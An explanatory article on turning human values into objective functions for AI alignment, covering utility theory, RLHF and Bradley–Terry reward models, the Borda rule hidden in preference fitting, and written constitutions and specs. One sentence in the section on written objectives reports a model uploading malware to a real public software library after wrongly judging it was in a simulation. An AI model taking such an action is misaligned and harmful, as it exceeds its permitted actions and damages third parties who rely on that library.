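# Encoding stakeholder values in formal objective functions for AI alignment

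## From what people value to what a system optimizes

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human intentions or values. Most current systems get their behaviour from optimization. Developers choose a formula, called the *objective function*, that scores what the system does, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to raise the score. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through several rounds of training, each with a different objective function.

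People do not hold their values as mathematical functions. They may care about honesty and about being spoken to as adults, but they seldom know how much of one they would trade for the other, and they disagree among themselves. Someone therefore has to translate their values into an objective function. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimization in general-purpose AI, attributes this need to the learning algorithm, which requires an explicit mathematical function, whereas human goals are mostly implicit. According to the paper, even a single person rarely has a coherent function in mind for a developer to copy. The tools for the translation come largely from economics and from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

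### Three answers to a contested question

A user asks an AI assistant whether her country should bring back the death penalty. The assistant can answer plainly and give a verdict (P). It can hedge, laying out the considerations and qualifying whatever it concludes (H). Or it can refuse (R). Suppose that exactly 100 people have a stake in how the assistant handles such questions, and that each of them reports a ranking honestly:

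| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | P | H | R |
| 40 | H | R | P |

Both rankings are understandable. The 60 want an assistant that trusts them to hear an opinion, and a refusal is no use to them. The 40 would rather the assistant kept quiet, because they worry about one system giving the same verdict to millions of people. Both concerns appear in *Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. Anthropic rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, and also warns that a model which nudges its many users towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

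The developer has to choose one default for everybody. P is the first choice of 60 people and the last choice of 40. H is nobody's last choice, but most people prefer something else. Which answer should the developer train the assistant to give?

### Values, preferences and scores

Researchers use the vocabulary of this field loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. A few distinctions are important enough to define at the start.

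A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests a system affects, whether or not they build, buy or use it. A *value* is what a person cares about and would give as a reason for a choice. A *preference* is only a ranking of options. The table above contains only preferences. One of the 40 may rank P last because she fears mass influence on public opinion, while her neighbour may do so because he thinks the assistant gets its facts wrong. Their rankings are identical today, but only his would change if the developer made the assistant more accurate.

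A *utility function* gives each outcome a number that represents how strongly one person prefers it, so it carries more information than a ranking. Two people among the 60 could rank P, H and R in the same order but differ in how much they prefer one to another. Someone who scores them at 10, 9 and 0 barely minds whether the assistant hedges, while someone who scores them at 10, 1 and 0 minds a great deal.

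*Encoding* turns a person's values into a formal object, such as a ranking, a score, a weight or a written rule. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want. For example, a social network might maximize the time users spend on the site because it has no measure of whether they are glad to have spent it. The *encoding gap* is the difference between what stakeholders value and what the formal objective rewards.

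### The chain from values to behaviour

Four steps link people's values to a system's behaviour. First, someone elicits the values by asking questions, collecting votes or observing choices. The results are then encoded. Next, an *aggregation rule* combines many people's encodings into one ranking, choice or objective. Finally, an algorithm optimizes a *policy*, the rule that determines how likely the system is to give each output.

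The whole chain is easiest to see outside chatbots. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) runs it for a policy that allocates heart transplants. The method describes each possible outcome by a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$, and encodes each stakeholder's values as a matching list of non-negative weights, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}^{(i)}$, which it rescales to length one. With $m$ stakeholders, the aggregate is the plain average:

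$$\bar{\mathbf{u}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{\mathbf{u}}^{(i)}$$

An outcome's score is then the sum of its features, each multiplied by its average weight, and the allocation policy maximizes that score. Maximizing the score is the same as maximizing the total of the stakeholders' elicited utilities, so the rule is utilitarian.

The choice of rescaling affects the result. In an example with two stakeholders and two features, the first stakeholder cares only about feature one, and the second cares about both equally. If each list of weights must have a geometric length of one, the average weighs feature one about 2.4 times as heavily as feature two. If each list must instead sum to one, which the paper mentions as an alternative, the ratio is 3, even though the stakeholders' values are the same. Rescaling also makes every stakeholder's list the same overall size, so a person whose life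 depends on the outcome counts no more than a person with a mild opinion. One can defend this as equal treatment, but someone has to decide whether to treat people this way.

Each operation can lose something. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026), a paper on the diffusion models that generate images, calls the accumulated loss the "Human-Proxy Gap" and distinguishes it from prediction error. A learned score might predict perfectly which of two answers a hurried evaluator will tick. If hurried evaluators tick the more confident answer but users wanted the more accurate one, the prediction error is zero and the gap is large. More data of the same kind would not narrow the gap, and neither would a better aggregation rule, because the rule receives only what the encoding has kept.

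### Learning the objective from comparisons

The most common version of the chain in language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces it to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents for Atari games and robotics from people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to language models in 2022 with InstructGPT.

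The recipe has three stages. First, developers collect demonstrations of good answers and train a starting policy to imitate them. Second, people compare pairs of the model's outputs and mark the better one, and developers use the marks to train a *reward model*, a learned function that gives any output a score. The usual link between marks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person picks one output over another depends on the difference between their scores. Third, an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started:

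$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy $\pi$'s answer, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

The learned $r$ stands in for the unknown reward that people would really assign, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) makes explicit, so it is a proxy in the sense defined above. A popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. That saves a stage of engineering, but the proxy remains, because the resulting policy is the best one for some reward function, which one can derive from the policy.

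RLHF aggregates preferences in its second stage, though no stage has that name, when developers pool many people's comparisons and fit one score to all of them. If the 100 people in the example served as evaluators and compared P with H, sixty would choose P and forty would choose H. A model with a single score for each answer cannot represent two groups who want different things, so it treats the split as if everyone slightly preferred P and chose with some randomness. *Fair Agents* (2026), a paper on personalization systems with several stakeholders, complains more generally that RLHF tends to treat disagreement among evaluators as noise. Pooling is in effect a vote, even if the developers never chose a voting rule. Under standard assumptions, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

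### Writing the objective down

Developers can also encode values as text. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, OpenAI has had its Model Spec since 2024, and Microsoft published a code of conduct for its models in September 2026. A training algorithm cannot maximize a paragraph of English, so developers must first turn the text into data. Anthropic describes one method, in which Claude itself uses the constitution to produce example conversations, responses that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train later models. The process is similar to RLHF, except that a model, instead of evaluators, ranks the responses using principles that a few people wrote.

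Text can record the reasons behind a preference, but a ranking cannot. In the example, H covers two kinds of answer that Anthropic's constitution distinguishes. An assistant that hedges because the evidence is uncertain is being honest, while one that is deliberately vague to avoid controversy is guilty of "epistemic cowardice". Some of the 40 would surely accept the first and despise the second, but their ranking uses the same letter for both.

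That richness leaves room for interpretation, and a gap remains between intended and actual behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists reasons why its models do not yet fully follow the document. Training can lag behind revisions or accidentally teach the wrong thing, it never covers every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for reasons that produce the wrong ones elsewhere. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute said at a Harvard panel that he could not promise Claude always follows its constitution. Anthropic had disclosed a case in which its model Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library.

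### How to encode, and whose values

Much of the discussion conflates the technical question of how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them with the normative question of which values to encode, and whose. Even a perfect answer to the technical question would not answer the normative one. A developer who could train the assistant to give P, H or R with complete reliability would still have to choose among them.

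Engineers cannot build a system that accepts any values and leave the choice to others, because the method itself favours some values over others. Reinforcement learning maximizes a quantity, which suits moral theories that rank acts by the total good they produce. It is less suited to rights, which forbid doing certain things to a person however much others would gain. Korinek and Balwit (2022) note in *Aligned with Whom?* that a welfare function can include such a consideration as a penalty, but that it is hard to say how large the penalty should be. Any finite penalty would also allow the system to violate a right if others gained enough.

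OpenAI declines to answer part of the normative question. It does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as their own goal, because the company would then be making moral judgments at a very broad level. Its models instead follow a chain of command, with a small set of hard rules at the top and, below them, defaults that developers and users can override. This reduces how much OpenAI decides for others, but someone at OpenAI still writes the defaults, which apply to everyone who never changes a setting. Staff across the company propose and approve the text, and they also draw on public feedback. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers on its constitution. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, pointed out at the same panel that the document does not come from the governed, as a legal constitution does, and that Anthropic has been open about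 this.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, accepts the split between technical and normative questions but objects that it doesn't help answer the normative ones. He proposes asking whether a system's objective is right, whether the people in charge can see what the system is doing, and whose interests count in practice. A system can do well on two of these and fail on the third.

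### People who never use the system

Customers can influence a company by complaining or leaving, but other stakeholders have no such influence. Korinek and Balwit account for these stakeholders by distinguishing direct from social alignment. A system has *direct alignment* when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or firm that runs it. It has *social alignment* when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated.

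Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarization. If Mark is dismayed, his objective was too narrow for what he himself wanted. Direct alignment has failed, and a better encoding of his goals would help. If he instead learns of the polarization and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is social. Encoding his goals better would not help the people harmed by the polarization, who need rules that bind Mark or a say in the objective. Korinek and Balwit allow for some externalities. A system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having if society would choose that balance of benefit and harm.

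Anthropic makes a related distinction between Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should follow, and third parties, whose interests it should still weigh. The company compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Ordinary RLHF has no equivalent of these codes, so third parties' interests affect the objective only if an evaluator happens to think of them while comparing two answers.

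The distinction also matters for an obvious solution to the example, letting each person set their own assistant to P, H or R. This satisfies people who care only about the answers they receive themselves. It does not satisfy those among the 40 who rank P last because of how plain verdicts affect public opinion, since they object to other people's assistants giving such verdicts. People disagree about whether such a preference should count at all. It may be a fair complaint about an externality or a wish to control what others are allowed to hear, and the ranking H, R, P is the same in either case.

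## Turning one person's values into a score

Even with only one stakeholder, and so no disagreement to resolve, a developer would still have to turn that person's values into a number that an algorithm can maximize, and the person may not have such a number. This section therefore considers just one of the 100 people, from the 60 who ranked a plain verdict (P) first, a hedged answer (H) second and a refusal (R) last.

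### From a ranking to a utility function

Her ranking does not show how far apart the three answers are. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how to recover the distances, by considering her preferences over gambles as well as certainties. Their theorem requires those preferences to satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: she can compare any two gambles, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
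- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: her preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities, so if she ranks A above B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still does when both come with the same fixed chance of getting some third thing instead.

If all four hold, there is a utility function $u$ that reproduces every one of her preferences. Take a gamble $L$ that yields outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, and a gamble $M$ that yields it with probability $q_i$. She likes $L$ at least as much as $M$ exactly when its expected utility is at least as high:

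$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i)$$

We can find her utility for H by setting $u(P)=1$ and $u(R)=0$ and offering her a choice between an assistant that always hedges and one that gives a plain verdict with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses. If she has no preference between them at $p = 0.9$, her utility for H is 0.9. Someone with the same ranking who is indifferent at $p = 0.1$ has a utility for H of 0.1. These are the two people from earlier who scored the answers at 10, 9, 0 and at 10, 1, 0.

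Using 1 and 0 as the end points was arbitrary. If $u$ represents her preferences, so does $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Multiplying 10, 9 and 0 by five and adding twenty gives 70, 65 and 20, which lead to the same choices. The step from H to P is one ninth of the step from R to H on both scales, so differences can be meaningfully compared. But "P is worth 10" means nothing by itself, because the scale has no natural zero or unit. For the same reason, her numbers can't be compared with anyone else's without a further assumption.

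Real people violate the axioms. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. Removing an 89% chance of \$1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so these preferences violate independence and no utility function fits them. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) cites this paradox as one reason to doubt that a person optimizes any single number. One can reply that these people are making a mistake they would want to correct, but that reply is harder to give for violations of completeness.

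### Options that a person cannot rank

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone choosing between two countries. In one she would live in a democracy but at severe risk of poverty, and in the other she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either life is better, which raises the question of whether she is indifferent between them.

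Philosophers test this with the *small-improvement argument*. If she were exactly indifferent, even a small improvement to one option, such as a slightly higher income in the democracy, would make her choose it. But most people in her position would still be just as torn. So she isn't indifferent, and she doesn't prefer either option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

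A person may know all the facts and still find no particular rate at which she would trade political freedom for material security. A defender of completeness can say that this person has a preference she hasn't discovered yet. That is surely true of some hard choices that another week of thought would settle, but it is less convincing here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences.

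Another defence of completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose she holds the improved democracy option. She has no preference between it and the secure country, so she might agree to swap. She also has no preference between the secure country and the original democracy, so she might swap again and end up with something strictly worse than what she started with. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this answer from the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen and conclude that preferences can be rational without being complete. The rule does make her choices depend on her history, which defenders of completeness can count as a drawback.

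It is possible to represent a gap mathematically by using several utility functions at once. Suppose that our stakeholder cares about two qualities in an answer: candour, and restraint in influencing what millions of people think. On a scale of 0 to 10, she rates the answers like this:

| Answer | Candour | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| H | 6 | 6 |
| R | 0 | 10 |

If $w$ is the weight on candour, an answer's utility is $w$ times its candour plus $(1-w)$ times its restraint. She can't name one correct weight, but anything from 0.55 to 0.75 seems reasonable to her. Each weight in that range gives a different utility function, and she prefers one answer to another only if it scores higher under every one. P scores between 5.5 and 7.5, H always scores 6, and R never scores more than 4.5. So she prefers both P and H to R, but has no preference between P and H. A slightly more candid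 hedge, with a candour of 6.5, would score higher than H at every weight, but she would still have no preference between it and P, as in the small-improvement argument. Her reported ranking put P above H only because the form required an order.

An assistant still has to respond, because she has ruled out refusing. The developer needs a further rule for choosing between P and H. Using the middle weight, 0.65, favours P by 6.5 to 6. Choosing the answer with the better worst case favours H by 6 to 5.5. The developer could also toss a coin, or ask her again in case she has made up her mind. Whichever rule the developer picks adds something that she did not supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that treat a gap in people's preferences as a settled preference, and then reliably push them towards one career or one kind of society before they have formed a view.

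### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Forms can produce rankings that people don't really hold, so one might prefer to watch what people do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that observes behaviour and works backwards to a reward function that would explain it. To work backwards, the method needs some theory of how preferences lead to choices. The most common theory in AI is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of a choice $c$ grows exponentially with its expected utility:

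$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she chooses the best option more reliably. The model allows only for random mistakes. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object, people also deviate from their interests systematically, for example by reacting to a question's framing or misjudging small probabilities. If our stakeholder habitually clicks on whichever answer appears first, the method will treat those clicks as evidence that she likes the content of first answers.

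Could one learn her biases and her preferences together? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't separate them. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which covers what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all her rationality and irrationality. What an observer sees is the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Now define a reversed planner, $-p$, that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

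$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If she asks for a plain verdict every time, she may like plain verdicts and be good at getting what she likes, or she may detest them and be perfectly bad at avoiding them. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation can't show which is right. The Boltzmann formula has the same symmetry, because flipping the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves their product unchanged.

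The second explanation is absurd, but preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. The program for the reversed pair needs little more than two extra minus signs, so the pair is about as simple as the original. Other absurd pairs are simpler still. In one, she wants nothing and just carries out her policy. In another, her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else. Kloumann and Tygert also mention a function of this kind, and note that one can't usefully optimize it because writing it down requires already knowing the outcome. A sensible account of a person is much longer, because it has to cover details such as why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

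The reversal takes one line to prove, but the claim that sensible accounts are always more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments, and any measure of program length depends on the programming language. Still, the reversal alone shows that the observer must add an assumption that can't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People make them all the time and largely agree on them, which is how they understand one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make fairly good use of limited time and attention. That excludes the reversed explanation, but it does so by assuming from the start that people try to get what they want.

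Chatbot developers generally assume that evaluators are trying to choose the better answer, but an evaluator's choice can still be hard to interpret. If she picks the longer of two answers, she may value the detail, or she may have taken length as a sign of quality because she had only thirty seconds. The reward inferred from her choice depends on the assumptions made about her planner, the process that turns her values into choices.

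### Scores from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, is the Boltzmann formula applied to two options, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, give it in its usual form. The probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

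The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If P scores 1 higher than H, the model predicts that she will choose P about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Differences add up, so if P scores 1 higher than H and H scores 1 higher than R, P must score 2 higher than R, even if no one has compared P with R. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotator's actual choices as probable as possible.

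These scores resemble von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but a difference in utility reflects the gambles a person would accept, while a difference in Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently she chooses. If she mildly prefers P to H but picks P every time, the best fit pushes the scores infinitely far apart, because no finite difference predicts a 100% choice rate. Only the limits that developers build into training keep the scores finite. If the choice matters enormously to her but she is torn and picks P 55% of the time, the scores will differ by only 0.2. A reader who takes the scores as strength of feeling would wrongly conclude that she cares more about the first choice than the second.

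Like a ranking, a bare comparison omits her reasons. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that one value can support opposite conclusions. Someone who cares about the good of the community might defend a polluting factory for its jobs or oppose it for its smoke. A click also doesn't record how sure she was, and it comes from one context. Stańczak and colleagues compare a reward function to an incomplete contract, which can't specify what to do in every situation. Their example is an assistant that suggests an evening at a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is forbidden. An annotator's liking that suggestion at home doesn't show whether she would like it there.

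### How steady the judgments are

If annotators' choices reflected fixed preferences, the same person would mostly choose the same way twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about their users, included a small test of this. Participants rated one answer as much better or slightly better than another, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. When their first verdict had been "slightly better", they agreed with themselves so seldom that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. The researchers had already discarded 151 of 972 judgments for reasons such as failed attention checks, so carelessness does not easily explain the inconsistency.

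Ten people is a small sample, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found a similar problem in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored AI systems' answers to ordinary and safety-related questions. The typical annotator routinely gave inconsistent scores for similar prompts, so the problem was not limited to a few unreliable annotators. Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, since two similar prompts can differ in a way that matters to the annotator.

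The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person's choices will sometimes change, so instability alone doesn't refute it. With a score difference of 0.2, two independent choices by the same person will agree only about half the time. With a difference of 3, they will agree 91% of the time. If the inconsistency is random, a developer can average it out by collecting more comparisons, but averaging doesn't remove a systematic effect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite older survey research in which changing the order of the questions changed people's assessments of their own values. If every annotator sees the questions in the same order, more data will make the developer more confident in a score that partly measures the effect of that order.

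Discarding the "slightly better" choices leaves a cleaner signal, but it also removes the close calls, where someone has to give up some candour for some restraint. A developer most needs to know what that person values in these cases.

### Objective, constraint, weight or nothing

Even with perfect knowledge of what she values, the developer has to decide where each value goes in the formula. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, distinguish values that a designer maximizes, values that a designer turns into constraints, and values that a designer leaves out. A designer can also combine several values into one objective by giving each a weight. Applied to the ratings above, these choices are enough to produce all three answers from the same person:

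| Treatment of her two values | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximize candour, omit restraint | P |
| Maximize candour, require restraint of at least 5 | H |
| Maximize candour, require restraint of at least 7 | R |
| Weigh them, with 0.65 on candour | P |
| Weigh them, with 0.58 on candour | H |

Both weights lie within the range that she found reasonable.

A constraint suits something she regards as non-negotiable, but it has no influence once the system satisfies it. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilized flats in a new tower. The most profitable tower will usually include exactly that number. They also compare two ways to run a city's transport. Private companies could maximize profit while guaranteeing some access to poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximize access within a budget. Both formulas include access and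 money, but they may lead to very different service for those neighbourhoods.

Making a value the objective can go wrong in the opposite direction. If safety were the only objective in designing a car, the best car would be one that never left the garage. Buyers want a car that is safe enough and also takes them places, so safety is closer to a constraint, even though car makers like to say it comes first.

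Kloumann and Tygert argue that, where people disagree or are uncertain, setting constraints and revising them quickly, as legal systems do, can be more robust than optimizing an objective. They make an exception when too many people push against the constraints. Laufer and colleagues' tower shows why that exception matters for AI, because a strong optimizer pushes against every constraint that keeps it from a higher score.

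Leaving a value out is the easiest of these choices to make by accident, because it needs no decision. Laufer and colleagues describe a shirt company that minimizes the cost of its fabric and ends up with a supplier whose factory is dangerous. The formula looks the same whether the company never thought about working conditions or deliberately ignored them.

### Two systems built from people's judgments

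Kidney exchanges faced these choices early. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with other patients in the same position. An algorithm searches for the best set of swaps, using priorities that committees have set largely ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried instead to derive the priorities from ordinary people's moral judgments, which they collected in surveys in 2016 and 2017.

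The researchers first asked 100 people online which attributes of a patient a kidney policy should and should not consider. Eighty mentioned age, 53 mentioned behaviour that affects health, and 44 mentioned general health. The instructions had used age as an example, which the researchers admit probably raised its count. They kept only these top three attributes. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 in favour and 5 against, so whether a patient has small children doesn't affect the final scores.

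Next, 289 other people chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Every participant judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients, and the researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 answers. They reported the exponential of each patient's score, $p_i$, so the modeled probability of choosing patient $i$ over patient $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The value was 1 for the young, healthy, rare drinker, 0.236 for the same patient with skin cancer in remission, and 0.003 for the old, heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission.

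The first two scores imply that about 81% of people would choose the patient without cancer, but not that saving him is four times as important. Freedman and colleagues also hadn't asked anyone to choose between saving one patient and saving two. So their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, makes that number a constraint, and uses the scores only to choose among solutions that reach it.

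In simulations of a five-year period, the standard algorithm and the new one both matched about 62% of patients overall. The standard algorithm treated all eight kinds of patient about equally, whereas the new one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Most of the difference affected patients who were hard to match because of their own blood type or their donor's. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the matches hardly changed.

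That result is reassuring for this design, because comparisons reveal the order of the scores more reliably than the distances between them. It would not hold if the formula used the scores differently. If the algorithm maximized the total score, it would save one patient with a score of 1 over two patients with scores of 0.236 each, but with evenly spaced scores it would save the two. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They thought an exchange should first consult patients, donors and surgeons.

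*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a project with the people affected by decisions at 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organizations that need it. The nonprofit must choose which organization receives each donation. Sending food to the nearest one saves volunteers' time but may leave out the places that need it most. Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each built a computational model of how they thought the choice should be made. Each participant kept a separate model, whereas the kidney study gave each kind of patient one score for everybody. For every donation, each model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings into a recommendation for the staff.

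Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. On historical data, the combined algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the organization's managers had been making decisions. But Lee and colleagues also found that how the models are built may influence the beliefs people express. People's confidence in a model is some evidence that it fits their beliefs, but they may also come to believe what the exercise led them to write down.

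### Whether a score needs reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would expect this, because they think people construct preferences from their values and reasons instead of looking them up. They call preference a "thin" concept because it contains only the idea that one thing is better than another. Values such as honesty, helpfulness or beauty are "thick" because calling something honest, helpful or beautiful both describes and evaluates it. To decide whether an answer is helpful, for example, a person has to work out what the user is trying to do and whether the answer gets her closer to it. A utility function keeps only the result of that reasoning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a system to represent the steps separately, first evaluating the options on each value, then weighing the values against each other where the person is willing to, and only then deciding.

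Economists traditionally answer that a utility function is meant to represent a person's choices, not the reasons behind them. On this view, a system that chooses as she would has served her, whatever she was thinking. A number is also compact and easy to optimize, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want any replacement to keep these advantages. They also accept that a score can work well within a narrow task, where people are often willing to trade their values off against one another. Kloumann and Tygert give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which can fit into a household even if its idea of morality is very simple.

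How useful this answer is depends on whether the system will handle only choices like the ones she has already made. For example, the two neighbours who ranked P last for different reasons could share one set of scores, but only until the developer fixed the factual errors that bothered one of them.

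## How training on human preferences combines people's judgments

Fitting one reward model to many people's comparisons is in effect a vote, and the standard fitting method uses a voting rule that is nearly 250 years old.

Suppose all 100 people in the example compare every pair of answers. A plain verdict (P) beats both a hedge (H) and a refusal (R) by 60 to 40, which makes it the *Condorcet winner*, an option that wins a majority vote against each of the others. A reward model that can give each answer any score will still score H highest.

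### The Borda rule inside the fit

With three answers to compare, an answer's Borda score is simply the average of its two win rates:

| Answer | Against P | Against H | Against R | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| H | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| R | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The theorem concerns a single prompt. If the data are unlimited, every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and the model can give each answer any score it likes, then the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers by Borda score. To see why, write $p(y \succ z)$ for the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the Bradley–Terry prediction at a score difference of $t$. Training picks the scores $r$ that minimize

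$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} p(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For answer $y$, this gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - p(y \succ z)\Big] = 0$$

So the model's predicted win rate for $y$, averaged over the other answers, equals $y$'s actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. If one answer has a higher $r$ than another, the model predicts that it does better against every third answer and wins more often than not when the two are compared. Its average predicted win rate is therefore higher, and so is its Borda score.

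In the example, the best fit puts H about 0.31 above P, and P about 1.24 above R. The model then predicts that 58% of people will choose H over P (actually 40%), 78% will choose P over R (actually 60%), and 82% will choose H over R (actually 100%). Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points. Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, because the fit only has to match each answer's average win rate, and the errors cancel in that average.

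*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the result through the statistical literature. Ernst Zermelo derived the equation above in 1929 while working out how to score tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Anderson and colleagues connected it to Borda's voting rule in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates it for RLHF, with a proof that also covers the usual penalty on large scores.

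Borda favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority prefers, and H is nobody's last choice. H looks like a sensible compromise if the 60 barely mind a hedge, but if they mind a great deal, the rule has overridden a majority on something important to them. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

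Annotators, like voters under Borda, may also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 21 of the 60 pretend to prefer a refusal to a hedge, H's score falls to 0.595 and P wins with 0.6. They would have to know or guess how others are voting, but a group trying to influence a public feedback system could surely work this out.

### Hidden context

The reward model has to aggregate people's judgments because its input doesn't identify who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions she was following, her mood, and facts available to her but not to the model.

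Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if it adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility, under a mild condition on the noise. This supports the common practice of treating disagreement as noise, at least when annotators are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. The result doesn't apply to the death penalty question, because P divides people much more than H does.

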